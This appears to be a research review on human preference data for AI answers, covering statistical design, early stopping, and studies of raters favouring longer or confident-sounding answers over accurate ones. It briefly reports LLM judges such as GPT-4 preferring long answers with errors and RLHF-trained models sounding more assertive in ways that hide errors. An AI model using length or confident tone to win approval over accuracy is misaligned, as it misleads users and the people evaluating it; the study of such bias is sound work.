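Choices by the same rater are not independent, since someone who likes long answers will tend to pick them repeatedly. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar one rater's choices are to each other. If each rater makes m choices, the researcher needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many choices as if all were independent. With ten choices per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, so the requirement rises from 784 choices to about 1,140, from 114 raters.

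| True win rate | Independent choices | Choices at ten per rater |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 7,110 |
| 55% | 784 | 1,140 |
| 60% | 196 | 280 |

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and a pilot study should check it. In the three experiments that Acharya and colleagues reanalysed, allowing for repeated choices by the same person made the standard errors 1.78, 3.72 and 3.00 times as large. The squares of those factors, about 3, 14 and 9, are close to the number of tasks each respondent completed (about 3, 13 and 8), as if each person's extra tasks had added no information. These figures come from the neural-network method and may not carry over to a plain regression, but they suggest that treating votes as independent is risky.

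The standard remedy is to cluster standard errors by respondent, which allows for any pattern of correlation among one person's choices. An experiment on AI answers also needs to cluster by question, because the quirks of the same few texts affect every vote on a question.

Even a small correlation within questions can greatly increase the number of choices needed. Suppose the correlation is 0.02 and the researcher wants the result to hold for similar questions outside the experiment. Detecting the 55% win rate then takes about 3,200 choices with 24 questions, or about 1,700 with 48, instead of 1,140. With 12 questions, no number of raters would be enough, because the differences between questions alone would leave too much uncertainty. Money for a larger experiment may therefore be better spent on writing more questions than on recruiting more raters.

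Comparing two weights takes more votes than showing that either is above zero. In the invented example, the gap between correctness and length depends only on the last two mirror pairs, where the correct answer is the short one. Distinguishing weights of 0.75 and 0.65 would take about 1,570 independent votes on each of those pairs, or roughly 6,300 in all if all four pairs get equal numbers. Detecting interactions also takes many votes. If the longer answer wins 55% of the time when both answers are wrong and 50% when both are correct, detecting the difference takes about 1,560 votes on each kind of pair, four times as many in total as the 784 needed for length alone.

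LLM judges can't simply replace missing human raters. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo recommends using a set of human votes to estimate and correct the judge's bias. As a rule of thumb, the judge is worth including only if the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones is at least 0.4.

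In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tried replacing respondents entirely with models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave the models the demographic details of people from six published conjoint studies and had the models face the same choices. The models sometimes got the direction of an effect right but were poor at reproducing its size or the differences between groups. Newer models may do better, but an experiment meant to measure human preferences would first have to check them against human votes.

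### Stopping early

The sample sizes above assume that the researcher picks a number in advance and analyses the votes once. Online votes arrive continuously, and checking the results every day and stopping as soon as they look significant makes false positives more likely. Molitor and colleagues simulated an experiment in which no attribute had any effect and ran a standard test after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. At least one test was significant in about 35% of the simulations, instead of the intended 5%.

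Anytime-valid inference lets researchers check their results as often as they like. It replaces the usual test with a running measure of evidence called an e-process, which behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. Likewise, if an attribute has no effect, its e-process has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a researcher can stop and report an effect as soon as it reaches 20. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) extended the theory to people who each contribute several related choices.

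For one AMCE, the calculation needs only the number of raters, G, and the usual t-statistic (the estimate divided by its clustered standard error):

e = √r × [(1 + t²/(G − 1)) / (1 + r × t²/(G − 1))]^(G/2), where r = λ / (λ + G)

The constant λ sets the sample size at which the method is most precise, and the researcher has to choose λ before looking at any results. The guarantee is approximate and improves with more raters, so it doesn't justify stopping after the first dozen.

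The method also produces a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each look at the data, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. With the λ that Molitor and colleagues chose for 2,500 respondents, t must reach about 3.04 at the end instead of 1.96, so the final interval is about 55% wider than an ordinary one. When they reanalysed a study of 18,021 respondents' attitudes to asylum seekers, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of the 27 effects, and the wider intervals did so for 20.

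An experiment can end early if an effect is larger than expected. In simulations, stopping early reduced the planned sample by more than 20% on average when the true effect was 25% larger than planned for, and by close to 65% when it was twice as large as planned for. In the asylum study, the effect of a person's reason for migrating would have been clear after about 400 respondents, while the effect of coming from Syria would have taken about 5,800.

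Stopping at the first significant result can show that an effect is clearly above zero but leave its size poorly estimated. Molitor and colleagues suggest waiting until the interval is also narrow enough to be useful, which suits an experiment meant to compare weights. They also advise correcting for multiple tests, since a researcher who monitors four attributes has four chances of a false positive.

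Their method clusters only by respondent. It would support conclusions about the 24 fixed questions it was applied to, but wouldn't account for how much the results might differ on other questions. A researcher could account for that variation by adding new questions along with new raters and treating each batch of questions, with its own raters, as one cluster.

The method covers sums and differences of regression coefficients but not ratios, so it doesn't directly give an interval for words per error. It can still test a specific ratio. To test whether 50 extra words affect raters' choices half as much as correctness does, the researcher can monitor the AMCE of length minus half the AMCE of correctness and stop once the confidence sequence excludes zero.

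## Do people choose longer answers over more accurate ones?

Ordinary online raters did choose longer answers over more accurate ones in the published experiment closest to the boiling-water design. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Six answers had about 100 words and six had about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, three contained factual errors (one minor, about three minor or about three major), and two got the facts right but imitated a learner of English, with spelling or grammatical mistakes. GPT-4 sometimes left out the intended mistakes, so the researchers read every answer and edited it where necessary.

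This is a full factorial design with two attributes, type of flaw and length. The 12 versions form 66 pairs per question, and raters judged each pair in both left-right orders, which makes 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji recruited 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers judged about 14 pairs each and could declare a tie. A second group of 20 "experts" judged a sample of 200 pairs. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't specialists in the questions' subjects.

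### Length against errors

Wu and Aji converted the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Each version starts with 1,000 points, gains some when it wins and gives some up when it loses. If R is a version's rating and a tie counts as half a win, the expected result of a comparison is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. A lead of 100 Elo points equals 0.58 on the log-odds scale and gives the higher-rated version a 64% chance of winning.

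Four of the 12 versions form a two-by-two table of correctness and length:

| Version | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 |

Wu and Aji did not calculate separate weights for length and correctness, so these figures are a re-analysis of their ratings. Among crowd workers, extra length added 121 points to a correct answer and 88 to a wrong one, an average of 105. Correctness added 66 points to a long answer and 33 to a short one, an average of 50. Among experts, extra length added an average of 97 points and correctness added 234.

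| Average effect | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words instead of 50 | 105 points (wins 65%) | 97 points (wins 64%) |
| Correct instead of several major errors | 50 points (wins 57%) | 234 points (wins 79%) |

The crowd workers gave length about twice as much weight as correctness, while the experts gave correctness more than twice as much weight as length. In a two-by-two table, subtracting the average effect of correctness from that of length gives the rating gap between the long wrong answer and the short correct one. Among crowd workers, the long wrong answer is rated 55 points higher, so they should choose it 58% of the time. Among experts, the short correct answer is rated 137 points higher, so they should choose it 69% of the time.

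The errors were fairly obvious. One answer with major errors recommended treating stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The experts' figures are much less certain than the crowd workers'. Each version was in about 880 crowd comparisons but only about 33 expert ones. If every vote is treated as independent, the margin of error is roughly 33 points for the crowd workers' 55-point difference and 130 points for the experts' 137-point difference. The true margins are probably wider, because votes by the same rater or on the same question tend to be related. The experts' ratings also probably understate the real differences. Each comparison moves a rating by at most 32 points, so after 33 comparisons a rating has typically moved only about four fifths of the way from its starting value of 1,000 to its final level.

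Length helped correct answers more than wrong ones in both groups, the opposite of what we would expect if extra words mainly hid mistakes. But this difference is small enough that it could be chance, especially among the experts.

### Everyone rewarded length

The other eight versions make it possible to estimate the cost of each flaw. The factual and language errors below are compared with a correct answer of the same length, and the cost of being short is an average over all six types of answer:

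| Flaw | Cost among crowd workers (Elo points) | Cost among experts (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | −8 | 45 |
| About three minor factual errors | 39 | 147 |
| About three major factual errors | 50 | 234 |
| Spelling mistakes | 40 | 34 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 63 | 114 |
| 50 words instead of 100 | 93 | 154 |

Crowd workers penalized answers more for being short than for any kind of mistake, and more for bad grammar than for dangerous advice about coffee. One minor factual error had no detectable effect on their ratings.

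There is little sign in the ratings that experts like length less than crowd workers do. The gap between the long and short versions was larger among experts for five of the six types of answer, though there were too few expert votes to conclude that experts like length more. Wu and Aji conclude that the experts were the least biased towards length, based on how often each group chose the longer answer. The groups differed more clearly in how they treated factual errors, which the experts penalised heavily.

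Skimming could explain much of this. Anyone can see which answer is longer, but finding an error takes reading and some knowledge. Wu and Aji made crowd workers wait 20 seconds before submitting a vote, but most people need closer to 50 seconds to read two 100-word answers. The experts spent about two minutes on each pair. Skimming mostly reduces the weight of correctness, whereas random clicking reduces the weights of length and correctness about equally.

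On the 200 pairs that both groups judged, they agreed barely more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A developer who hired one group instead of the other would have trained a reward model on quite different preferences.

The early LLM judges in the experiment fell between the two groups. The same two-by-two calculation gives GPT-4 a weight of 269 points for length and 504 for correctness, and Claude-1 233 and 306. GPT-4 rated a long answer with several minor errors above a short correct one, by 1206 to 1096. It sometimes preferred a long answer even when its own written explanation pointed out major errors in it. A later model, GPT-4o, also tended to choose the longer answer in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long-form answers. In 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with people, it chose the lengthy answer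 and they had preferred the concise one.

### What was in the other 50 words?

GPT-4's instructions for short and long answers differed only in the length they asked for, roughly 50 words or 100. Nothing required the two versions to make the same claims. A 100-word answer about stress can mention exercise, sleep, diet, meditation and friends, while a 50-word answer may have to leave some of them out. So the 105 points reflect the combined value of length and anything that came with it, such as extra claims.

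Wu and Aji say a preference for longer text was unsurprising because the scoring criteria included level of detail. When they asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language, the experts strongly favoured longer answers on helpfulness.

Even the preference for a long wrong answer over a short correct one is hard to interpret. GPT-4 put about three major errors into each wrong answer, whether long or short, so the long ones had more room for good advice. A rater who ignored the errors might reasonably have found the long answer more useful. That seems unlikely to explain most of the votes, but the experiment can't rule it out.

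A cleaner experiment would keep the claims the same at both lengths. Some researchers have rewritten answers to be wordier, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for some of the pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), but none of the experiments here crosses that kind of control with planted factual errors.

### Reversing which answer is longer

Lawyers judging legal work should be less swayed by length than online workers judging advice about stress. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to evaluate answers to 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as analysing a court order or revising a contract clause. The median lawyer had ten years of experience.

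Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each answer at one of three levels of quality: excellent, good or intermediate. The instructions for each answer set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, to the same level. When lawyers compared two answers, they chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of those comparisons, and the excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. Always choosing the longer answer would therefore have recovered the intended order almost perfectly. The lawyers did much worse than that, so they weren't simply choosing by length, but length could still account for most of their success.

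To find out, Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in length. They kept the excellent answer and had the same model write a new version of the weaker one, with the same quality instructions and a word target of

target = 2 × (words in the excellent answer) − (words in the weaker answer)

For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 600, the target was 1,400 words, which kept the 400-word difference but reversed its direction. They accepted the first complete answer that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent one.

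Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 new judgements, each on a pair that the same lawyer had already judged in its original form:

| Comparison | Judgements | Excellent answer wins when longer | Excellent answer wins when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

When the weaker answer was longer, the lawyers chose it more often than not. Overall, the share of choices going to the stronger answer fell by 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1).

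Yang and colleagues split the original preference into two parts. Let L be the number of percentage points an answer gains by being the longer one, and Q the number the excellent answer gains from everything else. Then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 (excellent answer longer)

50 + Q − L = 43.7 (excellent answer shorter)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3. Adding them gives 100 + 2Q = 114, so Q is 7.0. In the original comparisons, the excellent answer's win rate was 20.3 points above an even split, and length accounts for 13.3 of those points, or about 66%. If the two answers had been equally long, the excellent one would have won 57% of the time.

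### How far to trust the split

The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the weaker answer changed only its length. The second assumption seems doubtful, because a model that has to turn 600 words into 1,400 may well add useful analysis.

If the additions made the weaker answer 10 percentage points more attractive because they were worth reading, L would be 8.3 and Q would be 12.0, so quality would have mattered more than length in the original comparisons. If the model instead reached its target by padding, and this made the weaker answer 5 points less attractive, L would be 15.8 and Q would be 4.5. The win rates are the same in every case. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that the figures don't separate a bias towards length from a reasonable preference for fuller analysis. In legal work, quality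 often means dealing with unusual cases and competing interpretations, which takes more words.

The intervals are also wide because there were only 12 lawyers. L could plausibly be from 5.7 to 20.5 points, and Q from 0.7 to 13.2, so length could account for less than half of the original advantage or nearly all of it. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they account for differences between lawyers but not for similarities between judgements on the same task. The follow-up also did not have lawyers judge any unchanged pairs again, so some of the drop could come from seeing the excellent answer a second time.

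The size of Q depends on how different the answers were. Yang and colleagues chose a method that made the quality levels hard to tell apart. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one only 69 times out of 100, whereas some of the alternatives they considered produced agreement of up to 90%. Lawyers gave the 7 points for a modest improvement in quality, and would presumably have given more for a larger one. The experiment suggests that length can outweigh a moderate difference in legal analysis. But the researchers didn't plant any errors, so it doesn't show that lawyers would accept legal errors in a longer memo.

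There is another puzzle in the original votes. Yang and colleagues sorted the comparisons into four groups by the difference in length:

| Difference in length (words) | Higher-level answer wins |
|---|---|
| 3–337 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 65.7% |

Yang and colleagues found no clear trend in the lawyers' preferences as the gap in length grew, although a lead of 1,000 words should have counted for far more than a lead of 200 if every extra word had the same value. They suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. If so, a rate such as "58 words per error" would be meaningless for documents of this size, because the second thousand words would add almost nothing to an answer's appeal.

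The lawyers also worked quickly, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. About half of the pairs differed by roughly 600 words or more, so the two answers together often ran to well over 1,000 words. Each answer appeared in two of a lawyer's comparisons, which would have saved some reading, but many lawyers probably still skimmed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the speed may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer text.

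### Longer answers are easier to believe

Raters could prefer longer answers because they enjoy the extra detail or because the length convinces them that the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the second possibility in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people in the United States a model's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The explanations came in three lengths, crossed with three levels of expressed certainty. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons. Depending on the model, the median length was 24 to 34 words for the middle ones and 64 to 115 for the longest.

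Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, the average participant would have rated the right one more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. Guessing would give 50%. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

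The participants were estimating whether an answer was correct, and long explanations raised their estimates without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This is better evidence of a mistake than a preference for length would be, because the long explanations contained more information and a participant could reasonably have found them more interesting. Most participants knew little about the subjects, which may also be true of many people who produce preference data. They never chose between two answers, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often the extra confidence would lead them to choose the longer one.

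*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports a similar result from a 2025 experiment in which people answered questions with a model's help. Adding an explanation made participants more likely to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation, only 17.2% of participants' answers were correct, a lower share than when it gave a wrong answer without one. Participants who saw an explanation were also more confident in their answers and less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

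People may catch errors more often in medium-length answers than in short or long ones. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge whether a model had answered 15 reasoning questions correctly. Eight of the answers were right, and seven ended in a wrong conclusion that didn't follow from the reasoning above it. Participants caught the error in an estimated 54% of medium-length answers, compared with 25% of short ones and 31% of long ones. They recognised correct answers 71% to 81% of the time, with little difference between lengths.

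Friedman and colleagues didn't assign the lengths, but sorted answers of 42 to 150 words into thirds afterwards. With only seven wrong answers across the three groups, one unusually obvious mistake could produce the whole pattern. The result is therefore weak evidence that a middle length gives readers enough reasoning to check without tiring them. They recommend a follow-up with answers of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information, which would be close to the experiment needed to follow up Wu and Aji's results.

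### When people prefer the shorter answer

The reverse control, which holds length constant and varies content, already exists for image descriptions. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) reports that, regardless of length, people reliably preferred more specific descriptions, meaning ones that better distinguished the image from other possible images. So people do notice content, at least when they can check it against a picture in front of them. A rater who doesn't know the temperature at which water boils on a mountain has no comparable way to check an answer about it.

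There is also some evidence that people prefer shorter answers. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), 191 parents and other caregivers rated GPT-4o's answers to questions about childhood infections. Many complained that answers were "too long" and asked for concise advice they could act on. Each additional point out of five for thoroughness (detail and depth) was associated with about twice the odds of being more satisfied with an answer. Ratings of comprehensiveness (the number of aspects covered) had no detectable association with satisfaction after accounting for the other ratings.

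That distinction would matter to someone writing a long answer, because another paragraph on the same point may have a different effect from a paragraph on a new one. However, the answers in Huang and colleagues' study came in four styles (brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic), so length wasn't the only difference between them. The analysis also compared people's ratings of an answer with their own overall satisfaction. The study therefore can't show how much a caregiver's opinion would have improved if the same answer had been shorter.

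Esposito makes a much stronger claim in *AI Should Be More Human, Not More Complex* (2025), that users of AI search "overwhelmingly prefer" concise answers with sources. Those answers differed from the elaborate ones in both length and sourcing, so users may have preferred them for the sources. Esposito also gives only an estimate of the number of participants, "10.000 (est.)", which is a reason to doubt the paper's other numbers.

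The amount of extra length may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, human raters tended to favour the longer answer when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. Neither tendency was strong, and the project did not control the answers' content. Still, the pattern fits the votes on Compar:IA, where extra length was associated with a much bigger advantage among short answers than among long ones. Wu and Aji compared answers of 50 and 100 words, and few readers would find either length too long.

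People sometimes say they value long answers even when they only skim them. In a small part of *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 11 people used health chatbots, one of which tended to give long answers. They often scanned these for relevant information, but when the researchers asked about length, they tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. If these users had voted on the answers, they might have favored text they had only skimmed.

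Requests for more detail are also more common than requests for less, at least in PRISM. Chen and colleagues found that 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, while 7% asked for a shorter one. Similarly, 32% praised detail and 12% praised brevity. People who leaned towards asking for shorter answers rewarded length only slightly less. The weight of length averaged 5.56 points and was 0.78 points lower for people who leaned one standard deviation further towards shorter answers, so even many of the people who asked for brevity probably gave higher scores to longer answers.

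## Does confident wording hide errors from raters?

Suppose two answers to the boiling-water question make the same claims, but one adds "I think" and "probably", and raters choose the firmer one 60% of the time. Some raters may like a firm tone for its own sake. Others may take it as a sign that the writer knows the physics, which makes them more confident that the answer is correct.

Two short formulas show why the votes can't separate these routes:

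score = a × confident + b × belief

belief = starting belief + k × confident

Belief is the rater's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Confident wording adds a to the score directly and bk through belief, where k is the change in belief and b is the change in score per unit of belief. From a 60% win rate, the analyst can infer only that a + bk is about 0.4. That rate could come from raters who like the tone but believe both versions equally (a = 0.4, k = 0), or from raters who are indifferent to tone but 20 percentage points surer that the confident version is correct (a = 0, b = 2, k = 0.2).

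A researcher can measure k by asking a second group how likely each answer is to be correct, and can then estimate b from planted errors. Suppose removing an error raises the second group's estimate by 0.3, and raters prefer the corrected answer to the wrong one 65% of the time. That preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.6, so b is about 0.6 / 0.3, or 2. This assumes that an error affects votes only by changing how likely raters think the answer is to be correct.

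Confident wording could also raise belief in right and wrong answers by different amounts. Suppose raters give a hedged answer a 70% chance of being correct when it is right and 45% when it is wrong. If confident wording raises these figures to 75% and 65%, the gap shrinks from 25 points to 10. The wording then hides errors in a stricter sense, because raters are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Detecting this requires an experiment that presents both right and wrong answers in both tones.

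### Hidden instructions and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first collected ratings of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers gave each text an overall score, by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked which of ten types of error each text contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also marked factual errors less consistently than refusals, so the estimated weight of factual errors is probably somewhat too small.

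For the main experiment, five language models wrote 1,500 texts. Some had no special instruction, and the rest had a hidden one to sound cautious, assertive, simple or complex. The cautious instruction told the model to write "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". Separate groups of crowd workers rated the texts' overall quality, errors and style, giving 7,200 annotations in all, including quality checks. The instructions might have changed how many errors the texts really contained, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table shows the share of texts in which each group found a factual error:

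| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The assertive texts had about twice the error rate of the cautious ones, yet crowd workers reported errors in them less than a third as often. These workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

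The 300 checks come to about 60 per instruction, or fewer once refusals are excluded, so the right-hand column is imprecise. The crowd workers' figure was 22 points below the researchers' for assertive texts and 5 points below for cautious ones. The difference between those gaps is 17 points, with a margin of error of about 15. The gap for assertive texts was only 6 points larger than for texts with no special instruction, which could easily be chance. The clearer finding is that cautious wording led people to report more errors. Some of those reports may have been false alarms, since the percentages don't show whether crowd workers marked the same texts as the researchers.

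Ratings of assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether assertive texts seem better or good texts seem more assertive. The question adds to the doubt because it was labelled "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was. People probably find a good answer persuasive whatever its tone.

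They also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. They treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

### Does liking come before belief?

Asking raters about accuracy works only if they can judge it separately from an answer's other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the question. A poor overall impression seems to have lowered their opinion of the answers' accuracy. A good impression of a confident answer could raise it in the same way, so raters may believe an answer partly because they like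 it.

Assertive wording may also hide repetition. Crowd workers reported repetition in 1.2% of assertive texts, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. The figures for texts with no special instruction were much closer, at 3.2% and 5.1%. Noticing a repeated sentence doesn't depend on trusting the writer, so assertive wording may create a good impression that hides all kinds of faults, or it may encourage people to skim.

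Question order also matters. Raters who had just checked a text for errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors. An experiment should therefore use separate groups of raters for preference and accuracy, or ask about accuracy only after raters have voted for the answer they prefer.

To avoid the problem of mixed impressions, a researcher could tell another group of raters which answers are correct before they choose. If the confident version normally wins 60% of votes but only 52% when raters know both versions are correct, the score gap falls from 0.4 to about 0.08. About four fifths of the preference would then have come from beliefs about correctness. This method isn't perfect either, because raters who know an answer is correct may find its hedges needless and dislike them more.

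### Crossing tone with planted errors

Hosking and colleagues varied one attribute at a time, so they never asked a model to be both assertive and simple. Raters also tended to see simple texts as less assertive and cautious texts as less complex, so it is hard to tell which attribute they responded to. This probably matters little for the main result, because crowd workers reported factual errors at nearly the same rate in simple and complex texts.

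Refusals are a more serious problem, rising from 3.5% with no special instruction to 24% with the cautious one. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the error comparisons, but the remaining cautious texts may have covered easier requests. Those texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The errors were the models' own, so those in assertive texts may have been harder to spot for reasons other than tone.

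A crossed design avoids these problems. The writer keeps the claims the same, plants the same error in half the answers, and writes every answer in both a confident and a hedged tone. The ten answers per question in the running example already include three of the four needed: the long, plain, correct answer in both tones and the long, plain, wrong answer in a confident tone. Adding a hedged version of that wrong answer takes only 24 more texts, for a total of 264.

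Manipulation checks should test how confident each answer sounds, even when the intended change was to something else. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite scientific and medical sentences. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence sound more certain as less certain. A model that lengthens an answer might therefore also make it sound more confident. The checks will need many raters, because people disagree about tone. When 129 people judged which of two texts sounded more certain, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

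Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came close to this crossed design, though without a choice between answers. They used 400 scenarios, each with a picture and a model's step-by-step explanation of whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They then randomly assigned a tone by changing words such as "might" and "definitely". Each of 800 participants judged a single explanation:

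| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Park and colleagues describe the first column as error detection, but it appears to include the sound explanations. Its three figures average 46%, which is between the rates at which participants reported errors in flawed explanations (about 58%) and sound ones (15.5%). Some of the fall from 50.4% to 40.5% could come from participants reporting fewer errors in sound explanations. Confident wording may make people less willing to report any error, without making them worse at distinguishing sound from flawed explanations. The drop was largest for missing steps, which were also the hardest flaw to spot.

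Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording reduces scrutiny but leaves agreement and trust largely unchanged. However, their study may have been too small to detect the effect of missed errors on agreement and trust. Among participants who saw a flawed explanation, those who noticed the flaw rated their agreement 0.78 points lower and their trust 1.13 points lower than those who missed it. If confident wording stops another 10 people in 100 from noticing, average agreement should rise by about 0.08 and trust by about 0.11. The observed differences between the hedged and confident groups were 0.08 and 0.14. The results are therefore about as consistent with missed errors raising agreement and trust as they are with no effect. This calculation assumes that noticing a flaw lowers agreement, but people who already disagreed with a verdict may have looked harder for mistakes.

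### Doubting an answer and disliking the hedge

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was personal for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's unclear, but it seems like"). The rest of each answer stayed the same. Participants could also look things up elsewhere.

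| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willing to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% | – |

Personal hedges made participants more accurate but less willing to use the system. If people vote the way they rate, a language model could lose votes by using wording that helps its users.

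Both kinds of hedge lowered participants' confidence in the answer. On a five-point scale, it fell from 3.88 to 3.44 with a personal hedge and from 3.95 to 3.65 with an impersonal one. But only the personal hedges made people less willing to use the system. This suggests that "I'm not sure" puts people off in some way beyond making them doubt the answer, which would be evidence for the direct route. The evidence is indirect, though, because participants rated their willingness only once, at the end, and never chose between two answers.

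A general warning may work differently from a hedge on a specific answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that risk warnings lowered people's trust in language models as a source of health information, but did not detectably change how confident they were in their decisions about whether to rely on an answer.

The measured effect of confident wording also depends on what it is compared with. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 people saw only the opening words of a fictional AI's answers to questions about capital cities, then decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it expressed certainty, but looked the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. An experiment that compared only plain and emphatic answers might therefore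 conclude that tone has no effect.

Zhou and colleagues also examined four preference datasets, one of them synthetic. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in preferred texts (2.72% compared with 2.95%). This pattern fits a dislike of hedging better than a liking for certainty. But the comparison didn't control for answer quality, so the hedged answers may have been worse. The same caveat applies to the apparent dislike of admitted limits in Chatbot Arena votes.

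### When the doubt is justified

In the medical experiment, hedges appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so they gave no clue about which answers to distrust. They still helped, probably because they prompted people to check. Participants in the group that saw personal hedges reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. A hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right.

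A hedge should be more useful when it appears where the model is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues compared people's estimates of whether answers were correct with the models' internal probabilities for those answers. The models' probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, but the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time. In the experiment that varied certainty as well as length, "I am not sure" lowered people's estimates sharply. When the researchers analysed only the responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

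That improvement did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could recognise when the model was probably wrong, but seldom knew the right answer.

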